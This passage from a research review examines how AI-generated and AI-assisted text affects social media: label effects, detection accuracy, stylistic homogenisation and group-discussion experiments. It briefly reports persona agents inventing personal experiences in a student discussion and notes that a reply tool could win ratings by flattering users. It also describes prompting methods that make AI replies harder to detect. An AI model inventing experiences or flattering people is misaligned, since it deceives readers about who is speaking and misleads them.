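People may also exaggerate their dislike of AI in ratings and stated intentions, because their answers have no consequences for them, but this explains only part of the evidence. It fits the 37% in Abel and Johnson's experiment who said they valued human writing more but offered no more for it. It does not explain why the Swiss readers, whose answers also had no consequences for them, became keener to read on, or why actual likes fell on TikTok.

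A like is real behaviour, but it is closer to a rating than to reading because it is a public sign of approval, often of the creator as much as the video. Someone might watch a labelled video to the end and enjoy it, yet not feel that its creator deserves a like. If labels mainly reduce approval, ratings and likes should fall while reading time stays about the same, which is roughly what happened. This explanation is a guess, however, because Carney and colleagues published figures for likes, comments and shares, but not for time spent watching.

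Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. TikTok's likes fell by 7% to 8%, a change small enough that detecting it takes a large study, and that one covered a million posts. A 7% fall in what Abel and Johnson's participants offered would have been about 1.3 cents, which their experiment was too small to detect. It was also too small to detect a slight drop in reading time, though it found no sign of a large one. A label may therefore slightly reduce both approval and the wish to read on, but the evidence is not consistent with most people refusing to continue reading labelled text once they have started it.

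The kind of text also matters, but researchers disagree about how. Seeger and colleagues found a larger penalty for emotional posts, while Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference between emotional and neutral stories, or between stories told in the first and third person. Both findings can be right, because readers know that the "I" in a short story is invented, whoever wrote it, and lose little when they learn that AI made up the narrator. They expect the "I" in a post about a miscarriage or a new job to be the person who posted it. If that difference is what matters, experiments on fiction and news underestimate how much people mind AI in personal posts. None of these studies compared a labelled personal post with a labelled story, so this is untested.

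Researchers also paid participants in these experiments to finish, and usually asked for their opinions only after they had read or watched everything. Abel and Johnson made everyone spend at least 30 seconds on the story and asked for offers once people were in the middle of it, when most would want to know how it ended. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to the decision to begin reading something labelled as AI. On a feed, people make that decision in a second or so for every post. A label that makes little difference to someone halfway through a story could still stop many people from starting it.

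### Whether people skip labelled posts

In the worked model of a feed, labels appeared most useful to readers deciding whether to open a post. None of these studies measured whether people skip labelled text posts in a real feed. The TikTok data come from a real feed, but they cover mostly visual posts and count reactions rather than skips. Gong and colleagues asked people about avoidance, but only after showing them the videos. Lin and Zhang used written posts but measured only credibility.

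An experiment could probably test whether an AI label changes how long people stop at a post. Platforms that label posts could leave the label off a random few and compare the times. Researchers without a platform's help could use a browser extension, as the detector companies do. It would add an AI label to some posts in a volunteer's feed and record how long each post stays on screen. It could even label human posts as AI without harming their authors, as long as only the volunteer saw the labels and learned afterwards which were false.

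An experiment that labels only some of the AI posts in people's feeds would not need an enormous number of volunteers. Suppose that people scroll straight past 70% of unlabeled AI posts and 73% of labeled ones. Researchers would need about 3,500 posts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 18% of the posts in a feed are AI-generated, as GPTZero estimated, 400 people who each saw 100 posts would supply about 7,200. In practice the researchers would need more people, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Volunteers who knew about the labels might also pay them more attention than other people do, so it would be better not to tell them until the end which part of the feed the study was about.

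## Comparing AI and human text without labels

In a blind comparison, readers see some texts by people and some by a model without knowing which are which, so any difference in their reactions comes from the texts rather than from labels. Among experiments on single posts, this is the closest to reading undisclosed AI text in a feed. The method works only if readers can't recognise the AI text, because those who can will also react to who wrote it.

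### Whether readers can tell

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested whether people could recognise text written by language models older than ChatGPT. Participants read self-descriptions like those on dating, professional and hospitality sites and could not tell which ones a model had written. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they did about equally badly in all three settings. They also tended to make the same mistakes, taking mentions of family, the first person and a chatty tone as signs of a human author, although the models used family words and "I" just as often as people did. In three further experiments, the researchers showed that a model could use these expectations to produce text that readers judged to be human more often than text people had written.

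Later results were slightly better. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, from 2024, people correctly told AI text from human text 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right about 61% of the human texts and 53% of the AI ones. For human social media comments, they were right 78% of the time.

SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) summarises the most relevant recent test, which Sejin Paik and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in November 2026. The 1,122 participants compared real posts about the 2024 U.S. presidential debate with AI-generated ones, and identified the AI post in 58.6% of comparisons. They did best with posts from TikTok and worst with posts from X. They tended to attribute negative posts to people and positive ones to AI.

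Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told SMC España that the "human" posts may have included AI text. The researchers used a program called Botometer, which he considers very unreliable, to check whether accounts were automated, and a real person can also post a chatbot's words. This probably didn't affect the result much. If AI wrote a fifth of the supposedly human posts, participants could only have guessed in those comparisons, and their accuracy in the others would have been about 61%, which is still poor. Gayo Avello also doubted that the result is a good argument for automatic filters. People have spam filters because spam is annoying, not because they fail to recognise it.

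In an experiment by Joos and colleagues with LinkedIn-style posts, participants recognised 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of those a model had reworked. They called 10.6% of the reworked posts "definitely human" and 5.1% of the human posts "definitely AI". About three-quarters of the judgements were about reworked posts, so a participant who always answered "AI" would have scored higher than nearly everyone else.

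A reader's suspicion, such as a comment accusing a poster of using ChatGPT, is still weak evidence that AI wrote a post. These participants suspected 43% of the reworked posts and about 22% of the human ones. If people with the same suspicion rates read 1,000 posts, of which AI wrote 180 (roughly GPTZero's estimate), they would suspect 77 of the AI posts and about 180 of the human ones. People would therefore have written about 70% of the posts they suspected.

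News readers are no better at telling AI text from human text. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who rated on a sliding scale whether a person or a machine had written each text. The average ratings for human and AI texts differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Text from models small enough to run on a laptop was as hard to tell from human writing as text from GPT-4o. People who reported more expertise in the subject judged more accurately, while political orientation made no clear difference.

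### Why software can do what readers can't

Software is much better at the same task. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025; final version in PNAS, 2026), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine openly available models write replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each time imitating a particular user. They then trained a classifier to separate the models' replies from the ones users had written.

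To make the AI replies harder to detect, the researchers gave the models a description of the user, then ten of the user's past replies, then relevant earlier posts, and finally extra training on users' replies. The best combinations lowered the classifier's accuracy by about ten percentage points, but it still sorted between 75% and 85% of replies correctly for the models that were hardest to detect. The researchers also had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that a second program rated most human. This usually cut accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but never to the 50% expected from guessing.

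Both results can be true because the software and the readers use different evidence. Once the models had the best instructions, the software's most useful clue was average word length, which nobody scrolling through replies tracks. Readers also can't learn from examples as a classifier does, because hardly anyone finds out whether a post they suspected was AI-generated. They can therefore go on believing that a mention of the author's children proves that a person wrote the post.

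Paik's participants associated negative posts with people, and they may have been partly right. Pagan and colleagues found that the models differed from people most persistently in emotional expression, and that a reply's toxicity remained a useful clue to its source even after all the improvements. The models were probably more polite than people, which would fit what the participants believed. But plenty of people write pleasant posts, and anyone can ask a chatbot to be rude, so tone is a poor guide to who wrote any one post.

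### Which text readers prefer

The best blind comparison of social media posts is *Understanding user engagement with cross-platform social media content* (Aldous, Salminen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 30 videos that the news outlet AJ+ had posted on Facebook, Instagram and X, and had GPT-4 write a post for each platform from the transcripts. They put the AI text into a copy of the original post, with the same layout and no like counts. Each of 892 Americans saw three videos from a platform they used, with both versions of the text in random order. For each video, participants chose the version they preferred and rated both on ten measures, such as clarity and how likely they were to share the post.

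| Platform | Chose the AI text | Chose AJ+'s text | Measures on which the AI text scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 541 (60%) | 362 | All ten |
| X | 481 (56%) | 377 | Call to action; likelihood of commenting |
| Instagram | No clear difference | No clear difference | Call to action; positive feeling |

Aldous and colleagues note that the AI text had a larger advantage on Facebook than on X and Instagram, where posts were shorter. Length is a plausible explanation, since a model has more room to be clear and well organised in a paragraph than in a sentence. But the Facebook posts also had different readers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of platform.

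The preference for GPT-4's text is modest. On Facebook, four in ten choices went to AJ+'s text, and most of the differences in ratings were small. The comparison may have favoured GPT-4, because AJ+ sometimes used the same caption on all three platforms while GPT-4 wrote a separate text for each. Some of the advantage may therefore come from tailoring that a person with more time could have done. Participants were also only predicting whether they would like or share a post.

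The researchers interviewed a chatbot playing typical participants, based on the survey data, to find out why people preferred one text or the other. The simulated Facebook users who preferred the AI text mentioned its readability and strong call to action, and those who preferred AJ+'s mentioned authenticity. These answers are a language model's interpretation of the ratings, so they are weak evidence of participants' reasons.

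Other blind tests mostly had similar results. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* cites earlier studies in which readers rated AI-generated poetry, fiction and persuasive writing above human work. *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people found AI-generated debate answers more authentic and relevant than the politicians' real ones. Most people in Pew's survey said they would think worse of a candidate who used AI this way, so people can evidently like AI-generated answers and still object to candidates using them.

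These tests are well behind the models people now use. GPT-4 wrote the AJ+ captions in August 2023. Joos and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a small open one, Gemma 3. Participants trusted Gemma's reworked posts less than Claude's but recognised them as AI less often (37% against 49%), so readers can trust a post less without being more likely to suspect AI. There seem to be no blind tests yet of whether readers prefer posts by the leading models of late 2026. It would be surprising if newer models did worse, but readers may have grown tired of the style.

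### A hundred good comments

*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) points out that researchers usually test AI text by comparing one AI text with one human text. This method can't detect sameness across many texts. For example, forty comments on a town's bus cuts may be equally good, but the thread is spoiled if they are all about fares.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a discussion could lose. Suppose people could make 34 different points about the bus cuts. Four are obvious, such as fares and traffic, and the other 30 occur to few people. For example, a nurse may know that the last bus now leaves ten minutes before the evening shift ends. Each comment makes one point, which is an obvious one in 40% of human comments and 96% of AI comments. Readers rate every comment equally highly.

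| Who wrote the comments | Different points in the whole thread | Different points a reader finds in ten random comments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by people | 30 | 8 |
| 50 by people | 23 | 8 |
| 50 by people and 50 by AI | 24 | 6 |
| 100 by AI | 8 | 4 |

Adding 50 AI comments to 50 human ones contributes about one new point and removes none. But a reader who stops after ten comments sees fewer of the points people made, because half of those ten are AI comments. Much more is lost if AI comments replace human ones, for example because people ask a chatbot for a comment instead of writing what they know, or leave a group full of repetitive posts.

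The 96% is a guess, and real people often repeat each other. If people made one of the four obvious points 90% of the time, their thread would be nearly as repetitive as the AI one. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much more varied human comments are, and researchers have to measure that.

### How researchers measure variety

One method is to score each text for some feature of its style, such as complexity, and calculate the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Suppose five authors' posts score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. If a chatbot edits the posts and they now score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the variance halves to 2 but the mean is still 5, so comparing the means would not reveal the change.

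Another method compares the meanings of texts. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues used both methods in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), research that Nature Human Behaviour published in 2026. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, with plain instructions such as to rephrase the text or improve its clarity. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% across the datasets and models they tested. The meaning barely changed, and 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. But rewriting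 can still lose detail. In one story, the narrator struggles against leather bindings on the wrists and ankles in a wooden chair, and a model asked for a more concise version kept only "straps" and "the chair".

Sourati and colleagues also checked whether real writing has become more uniform since ChatGPT's release. They tracked about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles from the site Patch and 80,000 computer science abstracts from 2018 on. The variance in complexity fell after the release in all three. For the abstracts and the stories, the share of texts that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later falls in variance.

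This evidence is weaker than the editing experiment. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, although the trend then became nearly three times as steep. Patch's articles became more uniform almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, so journalists' adoption of it is unlikely to be the cause, and AI use did not predict the later changes. The Reddit test covered effects up to 20 months later but used only 83 months of data, which left little to check the prediction against. None of the three sources is a social media discussion, since the Reddit texts were stories.

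The researchers were interested in uniformity partly because style reveals things about authors. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their finding that AI editing could hide clues to a person's identity, personality and mental health. In an argument about buses, this gives a fairer hearing to someone whose spelling or dialect would have made readers dismiss them, as defenders of AI writing help argue. But readers also lose useful clues, such as the turns of phrase that show a commenter really drives a bus.

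### Same style, or same opinions?

These results are about style. If a chatbot polishes a hundred people's comments and keeps the meaning of each, the thread will sound more uniform but contain the same points. The ChatGPT requests that Joos and colleagues collected were typically for this kind of reworking, which is reassuring about AI-assisted text.

AI-generated text is different because the model also chooses the points. Some evidence supports the assumption in Andrew Peterson's simulation that models mostly repeat common views. *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a study of how people and chatbots adapt to each other's language, cites research finding that AI output is less varied than human writing in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, and that people who write with AI help produce more similar content. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati,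 Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of the evidence, argues that language models could standardise reasoning as well as language.

Nobody seems to have compared how many different arguments appear in AI-generated and human comments on a social media platform, so claims that AI narrows the range of opinion online go beyond the evidence. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by taking discussions from before ChatGPT and asking a model for as many comments as people had posted, using the short requests that ordinary users type. Coders who don't know the source of the comments could then list the distinct points in each set.

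If the range does narrow, readers may also misjudge what other people think. If forty people each ask a chatbot for "a comment against the bus cuts" and post comments about fares, a councillor may conclude that fares are the town's main worry. Each person may agree with what they posted, but the topic may have come from the chatbot rather than from them. The comments are then good evidence that forty people oppose the cuts, but not of their reasons.

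### Better prompts and newer models

AI text may become harder to recognise as people learn to write better prompts and newer models write with more variety. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, examples of a user's past replies made the models' text harder to detect, and so did relevant earlier posts, by up to 10 percentage points. A description of the user's personality and interests made almost no difference. Joos and colleagues told models to rework posts without sounding like AI, and participants recognised those posts about as often as the others.

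Pagan and colleagues also found that making the models sound more human made their replies less similar in meaning to what the user had really written. On Bluesky, for example, the typical similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28. They see this as a trade-off between style and meaning, but it may be less of a problem than they suggest, because any post has many sensible replies and one that differs from the real reply may be just as good. Less predictable replies could even add variety to a discussion.

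The available studies do not show that better models write more like humans. Pagan and colleagues found that larger models were no more human-like than smaller ones. University College Cork's *New study reveals that AI cannot fully write like a human* reports that GPT-4's style was more uniform than GPT-3.5's, while human texts varied much more than either. One likely reason is that, after a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, models with this extra training were less human-like than models without it. If the training teaches a model to give its best-rated answer every time, it could both raise blind ratings and reduce variety. These older studies do not cover the leading models of late 2026, which may be more varied.

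Even a very capable model might not fix the sameness, because it comes partly from how people use the model. Anyone who asks a chatbot for thirty different arguments about the bus cuts will probably get thirty. But a hundred people who each ask for one argument don't know what the others received, and each has good reason to be happy with a clear comment about fares. A person could avoid this by telling the chatbot what they have seen for themselves, such as when the last bus leaves, but that depends much more on the person than on the model.

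## Experiments that put AI into a discussion

In the bus-cuts example, each comment was good enough on its own, but the thread lost most of its variety. Whether real conversations lose variety too depends on how people respond to each other. Some researchers therefore have small groups talk online, give some groups an AI tool or an AI participant, and compare the conversations. They usually randomize whole groups rather than individuals, because when one member uses a tool, the others read its output.

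### Four tools for writing comments

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Scientific Reports, 2026), Anders Giovanni Møller and three colleagues compared four tools. In January 2025 they recruited 680 people through Prolific, chosen to resemble the U.S. population, and put them in 136 groups of five. Each group had three ten-minute discussions on a site that looked like Reddit, one each on cats and dogs, whether oats are good for you, and universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone). Real Reddit comments opened each discussion, and participants could comment, reply to each other and react with one of seven emoji.

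Twenty-seven groups had no AI. Each of the others had one of four tools, all running on GPT-4o:

- a chat assistant beside the thread, which answered up to eight questions per topic
- suggested replies, which offered three ready-made answers to any comment: one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing
- feedback, which proposed improvements to a draft up to three times
- conversation starters, which gave ideas for joining in but left the wording to the participant

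With the chat assistant, comments averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 in the groups without AI. Conversation starters made participation more even. The researchers measured evenness with Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory. If *p* is the share of the group's comments that one person wrote, then

evenness = −(sum of *p* × log *p* over the five people) / log 5.

A group whose members write four comments each scores 1, and a group where one person writes everything scores 0. If one person writes 12 of 20 comments and the other four write two each, the score is 0.76. More even participation gives some support to the argument that AI help brings quieter people into discussions. But everyone had agreed to take part for pay, so this doesn't show that people who normally only read would start posting.

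Afterwards, each participant rated up to ten of the replies they had received for their value to the discussion, from 1 to 5. The ratings were lower in the chat and conversation-starter groups. The table compares each tool with no AI, adjusting for participants' age, gender, education, employment and party. The interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well.

| Tool | Used it at least once | Change in rating of replies | 95% interval | Change in comfort with AI on social media |
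|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 94% | −0.18 | −0.38 to 0.02 | +0.41 |
| Conversation starters | 72% | −0.29 | −0.49 to −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Feedback | 75% | −0.09 | −0.29 to 0.11 | +0.07 |
| Suggested replies | 64% | +0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | +0.25 |

Ratings were otherwise around 3.6, so even the largest fall is modest. Republicans rated the replies they received 0.25 points higher than Democrats did, which is nearly as large a difference. Only the fall for conversation starters is clearly more than chance, and the intervals are probably too narrow. They seem to have been calculated as if participants' ratings were independent, although five people who shared a dull conversation will all tend to give low ratings. If a fifth of the variation in ratings came from differences between groups, the intervals would be about a third wider, and the one for conversation starters would only just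 exclude zero.

People also used the dislike reaction more with every tool. But comments written with a conversation starter were more likely to get an answer. Their odds of a reply were 1.35 times as high, which would raise a 40% chance to about 47%. For the other three tools, the difference in replies could easily be chance. The conversation starter did most to get people talking to each other, but it also produced the replies they valued least. This may be because a stock opening question is easy to answer but seldom leads to much discussion.

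The people who had the chat assistant became more comfortable with AI on social media and more likely to say that its suggestions would get them to join discussions, even though they rated other people's replies no higher than the control groups did. Users asked the assistant casual questions about cats, but asked for facts about oats and for arguments for and against basic income. Of the 58 who left comments about the assistant, 12 said it helped with unfamiliar subjects. Some participants complained that the AI's wording did not sound like them.

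### Worse comments or more suspicion?

Møller and colleagues describe the lower quality as a negative spillover on conversations. People wrote some of the rated replies with the tool and some without it, so the declines in the table are effects on the whole conversation and do not measure how much worse unaided comments became.

The ratings may have been lower because the comments were worse, or because readers suspected AI and thought less of them. When asked whether others in their group had used AI help, people in the control groups said yes 13.8% of the time, compared with 38% to 44% in the groups with tools. The researchers did not tell participants whether the comments they read were AI-generated, but participants who had just watched a video about an AI button would probably assume that everyone else had the button too.

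The size of the effect suggests that suspicion is not the whole explanation. Suspicion rose by 24 to 30 percentage points, so for it alone to cause the fall of 0.29 points under conversation starters, suspecting someone would have to lower the rating of their replies by about a full point out of five. Raj and colleagues found that telling readers outright that AI wrote a story lowered its rating by about 0.3 points out of seven. Suspicion also rose among people with suggested replies, but their ratings did not fall. Conversation starters therefore probably did lead to less valuable comments, although wary readers might also give lower ratings to people they don't specifically suspect.

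A better experiment could vary the two causes independently. Some groups would have the tool and know it, others would have it without the readers knowing, and a third set would hear that members might be using AI when none were. The third set would show how much harm suspicion does when people write every comment.

Some evidence about suspicion comes from other settings. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), algorithm-suggested responses made people's chats faster and their language more positive. But participants who thought their partner was using more of these responses found the partner less cooperative, less friendly and more dominant. It is unclear which came first, because someone who finds a partner cold may conclude that a machine is writing the replies.

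*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024) provides better evidence of a spillover. People first interacted with either an AI or a person, then rated a caption by a different participant. Those who had dealt with the AI rated the caption 0.24 standard deviations lower, nearly as large a drop as the AI notice caused in Abel and Johnson's experiment. A second experiment produced almost the same result, and people's experience with chatbots made no difference. However, rating a caption is very different from reading a feed, and these results don't show how long the effect lasts.

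People who rely on support from strangers expect the problem to be serious. *PeerPen* (2026) reports interviews about an AI writing tool for online mental health communities. One interviewee worried about having to wonder, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" The interviewees expected that if such a tool became widely available, readers would doubt even the replies people wrote themselves. The researchers call this "authorship spillover" and point out that improving the AI's replies would not prevent it. The interviews don't test whether this would happen, but the fear fits the argument that messages of comfort depend most on who is speaking.

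### AI as a member of the group

AI can post in the discussion itself instead of helping people write. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that adds arguments nobody has raised. They ran two preregistered experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with a list of arguments, and the bot posted one that was missing, beginning with "Have you considered".

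In the first experiment, groups with the bot made an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups without it made 15.4 and groups with it made between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers presented the bot. It worked best as a "moderator" and made no detectable difference in the second experiment when it was presented as an ordinary participant. Adding "AI" to the bot's name did not significantly change the results. Similar labels usually lowered people's opinion of a text in the label experiments, but people can take up an argument without having any opinion of whoever raised it.

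The bot did not make participation more even. In the second experiment, people in groups with the bot also felt that they had less chance to contribute, and most rated the discussion as less representative of different perspectives. By the researchers' count, though, the range of arguments had widened. The bot's three messages in ten minutes can hardly have taken much space from anyone. Perhaps being told what the group had overlooked made people feel that their own contributions were inadequate.

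Vuk and colleagues took the arguments for the bot's comments from a survey of 66 experts in politics, research and civil society, and wrote the explanations themselves. The model only worked out which arguments were missing, so the comments were not AI-generated text in the sense used here. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help a group notice more points, but not that a model choosing its own points would add variety.

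Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, let models write their own comments. They first simulated discussions that started from real Reddit threads and compared the results with what people had written. The average similarity in meaning between two comments was 0.225 for people and 0.541 for ordinary AI agents. Giving the agents personas based on real Reddit users lowered it to 0.458. The measure doesn't count different arguments, but the result supports the worry that AI comments cover a narrower range of ideas than human ones. The AI comments were also more positive and much less toxic.

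The researchers then had 221 students discuss topics in nine threads over four days, either among themselves or with AI agents taking part. In the human-only threads, 63% of students received no reply, compared with 27% in threads with ordinary agents and 21% in threads with persona agents. Some of this fall must be due to the agents' own replies. More surprisingly, the agents also had a positive effect on the students' own comments, which became less similar to each other. Their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30, even though the agents in the simulation had been more repetitive than people.

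This may be because the ordinary agents asked more questions. Someone who replies to "what would you do instead?" may bring up a subject that nobody in the thread had mentioned. But a conversation can also become more varied by wandering off the point, and similarity scores don't distinguish new arguments from digressions. There were only about three threads per condition, so one unusually lively thread could have affected the averages considerably. The result is encouraging, but it needs repeating with many more threads.

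Persona agents tended to share personal experiences, which they cannot have had. Readers who care about who is speaking would probably object to these more than to the questions. The persona agents also did not make the students' comments any more varied than the ordinary agents did. A platform that wanted an agent to keep discussions going could probably get much the same result from a labelled one that asks questions, without the made-up experiences.

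### Summaries of the thread

AI summaries can change what people write in a thread without adding comments to it. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in simulated social media environments. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, with no systematic increase in toxicity or negative emotion, but they engaged less with the threads. The writer at Social Media Today had expected Facebook's comment summaries to reduce engagement too.

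Lower engagement may partly explain the better comments. Suppose ten people would comment on a post without a summary, five writing comments worth 6 out of 10 and five writing comments worth 4, for an average of 5. If a summary satisfies three of the weaker commenters and they don't comment, the average rises to 5.4 although nobody has written a better comment. A reader might still prefer the shorter thread. But a platform that wanted to help people write well would need to know whether the same people wrote better comments, and an average over those who comment cannot show that.

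Comments also became closer in meaning to the summaries. Heseltine and colleagues conclude that summaries anchor the discussion and shape how people put their political arguments. This could improve the comments, because people who have read a clear list of the main points are less likely to misunderstand the debate. It could also make the comments less varied. If a summary of the bus-cuts thread mentions fares and traffic but leaves out the nurse's point about the last bus, later commenters will probably discuss fares and traffic.

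The format of a summary also affects readers' opinions. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated discussion threads on political topics with two kinds of AI summary. Summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed pushed people towards the majority view more than reading the comments alone did. Summaries that described the discussion in words made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

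Either kind of summary can mislead without containing an error. Suppose 90 commenters oppose the bus cuts and 10 support them. A summary with one sentence for each side is true, but it doesn't show how lopsided the thread is. "90% oppose" is also true, but readers may mistake it for public opinion, even though commenters are a small and unrepresentative part of the town. The percentage would also include any comments that people had used AI to post in bulk.

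Researchers disagree about whether summaries put people off commenting. CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, an online review of Govers and colleagues' experiment, reports that the summaries did not significantly change people's willingness to engage, but the tone of the thread did. In *Through aggregation to deliberation*, Peters and Ziegele (2026) tested summaries of comment sections, not specifically AI ones, in an experiment with 643 people. They found that summaries reduced information overload and left people better informed, and that people who felt less overloaded were more willing to comment and wrote better comments.

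Differences in what the studies measured may explain most of this disagreement. Peters and Ziegele, like Govers and colleagues, asked about willingness, while Heseltine and colleagues looked at engagement within a simulated feed. Someone who has read a summary may feel ready to join a discussion but move on because they already have the information they wanted. Peters and Ziegele also assigned summaries at random, but not feelings of overload, so their evidence linking overload to commenting is weaker than their evidence on the effect of summaries. For example, people who find a topic easy may both feel less overloaded and write better comments about it.

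### Writing for people, advising them, or summarising

Much of the disagreement among these experiments comes from their testing different uses of AI. Some tools write comments, replacing part of what a person would have said. Others advise on a draft but leave the decision to its author, and others provide summaries, which change what everyone knows before they write. These three uses are unlikely to have the same effect on a conversation.

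The case for using AI to advise people in discussions began before ChatGPT had changed social media much. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen people an AI assistant during online conversations about divisive political issues. The assistant suggested other ways to word a message, using simple techniques for improving conversations, and the person could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original. The conversations went better, and people became more willing to understand opposing views and accept others' right to express them. More suggestions seemed to produce larger effects.

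The assistant in that experiment began with something a person already wanted to say. Feedback did the same in the experiment by Møller and colleagues, and it had no detectable effect on ratings. Conversation starters instead encouraged people to comment when they had nothing in mind to say, so it is not very surprising that readers valued those comments less. The distinction also helps explain why people wrote longer comments with the chat assistant, since they probably padded some of them with facts they had only just learned.

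Suggested replies do not fit this explanation. Ratings did not fall when the AI suggested whole comments, but they did when it supplied only ideas as conversation starters. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI-generated text were worse for a discussion than AI-assisted text. Participants could choose among three replies or ignore them all, so they may have posted only the ones they liked. They picked the agreeing reply 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21%, and people may value a reply more when it agrees with them. A tool could therefore earn good ratings by flattering people without improving the discussion.

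Heavy use of AI can make comments more alike, even when people value each one. In a randomised trial for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays with or without access to a language model. Heavy users' essays were similar to each other in meaning and unlike those people wrote alone. People who used the model only for advice or as a search engine wrote essays much closer to the unaided ones. But people chose how to use the model, and those who wanted only advice may have started with more to say. Heavy users also thought their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were no less satisfied with them, so people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how AI changes their writing.

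The trial used essays, not comments, and nobody had to read the others' work. Still, the result suggests that the same model could make a thread more or less varied, depending on whether people ask it to write their comment or to give an opinion on one they wrote themselves. Platforms have some control over this, since they decide whether the button next to the comment box writes a reply or criticises the user's draft.

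### Ten minutes with paid strangers

Most of these conversations lasted ten minutes, which is too short for some of the most important effects to appear. A reader who has seen a style three times, for example, may not be tired of it yet. Short sessions could also make the effects of AI look larger than they are, because people try new features more than familiar ones, especially when researchers have just shown them a video about the feature. Ninety-four percent of participants used the chat assistant at least once, a share that seems unlikely on a real platform.

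The participants were also strangers, and most had no reason to care about each other afterwards. In a real community, readers can judge from regular members' past posts how far to trust them, so a suspicious comment from a regular member does less damage than one from a stranger. A real community also has more to lose than paid participants do. If members of a mental health group stop believing that the replies come from people, the group may stop being useful to them.

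As in the label experiments, payment also removes the option of leaving, and people leaving did the most damage in the worked model of a feed. Someone paid $9.50 to complete three discussions will usually stay to the end, however dull they are. Payment distorts any measure of participation too, because people who would have ignored a discussion about oats have to say something. These experiments can detect that a conversation got worse, but they are badly suited to measuring whether people would have stayed in it.

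The discussion groups also had no algorithm deciding what people saw. In a group of five, everyone can read every comment, but in a feed a ranking system chooses a few out of thousands. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a more conservative direction. The experiment was not about AI text, but it shows that ranking can have its own effects, which small group discussions don't capture.

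Ranking could make the results for conversation starters worse. In a group of five, comments that draw replies but add little do limited harm because everyone also sees the better comments. An algorithm that rewards replies would push the better comments down the page.

AI text seems to draw responses on real platforms. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), an official Weibo bot that commented on people's posts made other users more likely to engage with those posts, but did not lead people to post more overall. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* found that LinkedIn posts with more AI writing drew somewhat more engagement than other posts by the same people.

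## How AI-written posts fare on LinkedIn and Reddit

Records of what people do on LinkedIn and Reddit can show effects that ten-minute experiments with paid strangers miss. But authors choose when to use AI instead of being randomly assigned to use it, and they may use it for different subjects or with different aims than when they write alone.

### The same author's posts, with more and less AI

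Changyang Wu and six colleagues dealt with part of this problem in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* by comparing posts by the same person. They collected 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 people between June 2025 and February 2026. The detector EditLens scored each post from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). Most people appear only once in the data, so the comparison uses 559,149 posts by 106,968 people.

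The median post drew 66 reactions and 5 comments, but the most popular 1% drew at least 5,074 of the two together. A few viral posts would dominate a simple average, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of each count. Slightly simplified, their model is

log(1 + engagement) = *a* × (post's AI score − author's average score) + *b* × (author's average score) + adjustments for author, followers, month and weekday + error.

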